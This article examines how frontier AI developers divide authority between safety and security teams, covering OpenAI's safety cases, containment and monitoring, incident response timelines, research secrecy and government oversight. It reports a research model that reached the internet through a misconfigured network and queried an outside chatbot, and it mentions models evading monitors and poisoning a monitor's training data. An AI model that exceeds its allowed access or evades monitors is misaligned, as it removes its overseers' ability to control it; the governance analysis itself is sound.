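OpenAI rewrote its rules over the following months. In August it said it would halt a process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Preparedness Framework was little help because OpenAI had left the safeguards for "critical" models to a future update. OpenAI had not written that update when the Astra model reached the "critical" threshold, as Not For Private Gain points out.

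On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write a safety case, a structured safety document, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The reviewers would include the head of a research department or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

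Giving each reviewer a veto helps safety, because a head of safety can then stop a run without winning a vote. But the list of reviewers, which may be incomplete, doesn't include a head of security. And because a veto can only stop things, it would not help a safety researcher who needs permission to do something the security rules forbid.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

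During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, and its monitors look especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. Most of these measures are security tools that protect against the model itself, so a safety team at OpenAI now depends heavily on how well the security team works.

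On 20 September, a research model got limited internet access through a badly configured part of the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that stopping the job took two and a half hours. That is longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced in August. The 30-minute rule may not have been in force yet, or may not have covered this kind of alert.

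The September guidelines might not have helped, because they pause a run when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, and somebody had acknowledged this one quickly. OpenAI has since made a stronger change, so that a job now stops automatically if a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet. A central control system can also stop any research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person may still take hours to give that order for other kinds of misbehaviour.

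The process settles disputes between safety and security over disclosing incidents. Any employee can propose a disclosure, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is an improvement on the summer, when OpenAI had no clear standard, although the group consists of company leaders who may prefer not to publish. OpenAI doesn't seem to have named anyone to decide disputes over access. The researcher who wants an unmonitored run would need an exception to OpenAI's rule of monitoring all use of its frontier models during research, and it isn't clear whom she should ask.

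### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

Anthropic puts more responsibility on one person. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2025), a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the whole policy, which covers both the security of model weights and the safeguards on use. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether the protections are good enough for a model to go ahead, and the officer must tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. This is close to having one executive for safety and security, although the officer does not necessarily manage the security team day to day.

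Google DeepMind relies more on committees. In 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework made senior councils responsible for approving the company's response to a dangerous ability in a model. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led one of them, the AGI Safety Council, at the time. The framework also recommends a level of security for the weights of models with particular abilities, so the councils can consider theft and misuse together.

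Both companies and OpenAI also set conditions for halting a model's development, as do five other companies in METR's comparison of twelve policies. These documents all cover large decisions, such as whether to train or release a model. None of the three companies appears to have published who makes the decision when a safety experiment would break a security rule, how often this happens or how long the decision takes. They also don't publish regular figures for each function's staff and budget. An embedded evaluator could collect most of this information without learning anything that would help a thief.

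### What strict security costs safety researchers

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal secrecy through a practice called "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for it. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers and blocked outside internet connections unless someone approved them. Earlier that year a former employee had complained that information about safety procedures was so divided up that staff couldn't tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

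Such rules slow all research, but they may slow safety research more. Nobody has a general theory of how to make a powerful model safe, so researchers mostly learn by experimenting on the most capable model they can get, which is also the one the company guards most closely. Interpretability researchers may need to export large amounts of data about a model's internals, and a security team may block the export because somebody could use the data to work out the weights. The company may also bar a safety team from using the newest model to speed up its work because nobody has yet shown that the model is trustworthy.

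Approval delays add up when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If an experiment takes two working days, a researcher can run ten in 20 working days. If each one first needs an approval that takes three days, she can run only four. A company could avoid much of this delay by approving common types of experiment in advance and individually reviewing only unusual ones.

Software causes similar delays. Researchers use many free, volunteer-maintained tools, any of which could contain malicious code. A company that wants to stop foreign states might replace these tools with its own versions. But fewer people use an internal tool, so its flaws may go unnoticed for a long time, and the extra engineers who write it add insider risk.

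The need-to-know rule also limits whom researchers can talk to. A team that builds monitors may not hear that another team has found a way for models to evade monitors. This kind of secrecy is the hardest to justify, because the finding can be useful to people who don't have the training method or the weights. A company could strictly limit access to its methods and still tell all its safety staff what it learns about failures.

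### Safety research that stays inside the company

Many findings never leave the company. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that collects accounts from current and former staff, expresses high confidence that leading developers keep some safety research to themselves, but much less confidence about why. Accounts differ even within OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked there, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, thought that it did publish most of its research on extreme risks. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks. Another former employee said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

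The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind made researchers wait six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. Former researchers said the company was especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than others. Two Anthropic researchers described a freer policy, in which teams weigh the value of publishing against the effort. One said they also consider commercial harm and possible misuse. These accounts come from a handful of conversations, and the two Anthropic researchers were praising their own employer, so they are weak evidence about which company is the most open.

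AI companies can have innocent reasons for not publishing safety research. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth one. Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as a working way past a model's safeguards. But a company might also keep a safety method secret because customers pay for reliable models, or because it expects stricter laws and wants to be the first to comply. It might even hide a method that works but costs too much, because people could ask why the company doesn't use it. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding" and cites a 2025 interview study of self-driving car companies, where some staff regarded safety data as a competitive advantage.

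This secrecy harms the public when a company releases a model that a rival's unpublished method would have made safer. Outside researchers also repeat work that a company has already done, or avoid an obvious question because they assume a company is working on it. Based on public information, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information about dangers doesn't seem to cover methods for dealing with them.

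### Why weak security would undo the research

Safety researchers who find security rules frustrating still need them, because someone who steals a model's weights can bypass the safeguards they built. An attacker could also sabotage their work without stealing anything. Companies often use one model to monitor another, and an attacker who added poisoned examples to the monitor's training data might train it to ignore a particular signal. Strict limits on data leaving the servers would not prevent this, and limits on incoming data are harder to enforce because research needs so much of it.

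Security also helps even when it cannot stop the strongest states. A government that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists and criminals, whereas a criminal group might sell it to anyone. Keeping out any attacker therefore reduces the number of people who could misuse the model.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants safety staff exempted from security rules, but it is less convincing as a defence of any particular rule. Guarding the weights and checking incoming data protect the research directly, while a three-day wait to run a routine test on an approved machine may protect very little. A security team could record how long its approvals take and how often it refuses requests, and the safety team could then show which rules hinder its work most.

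### Two governments' use of the words

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, and making chemical and biological weapons, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which it runs with the Home Office. "Security" here means the security of the country and its citizens. At an AI company, most of the institute's work would belong to the safety team. The institute has also kept studying models that act against their developers' intentions, including in its July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5.

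The United States has started asking AI companies about their internal teams under the voluntary White House Accord, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

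Auditors hired by the deadline may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. A company could also have a safety team under any of the three arrangements, including one in which the team can't stop anything. Each auditor will soon ask for something that a security rule forbids. The January standards could require each company to name who decides on such requests and set a time limit for answering them.
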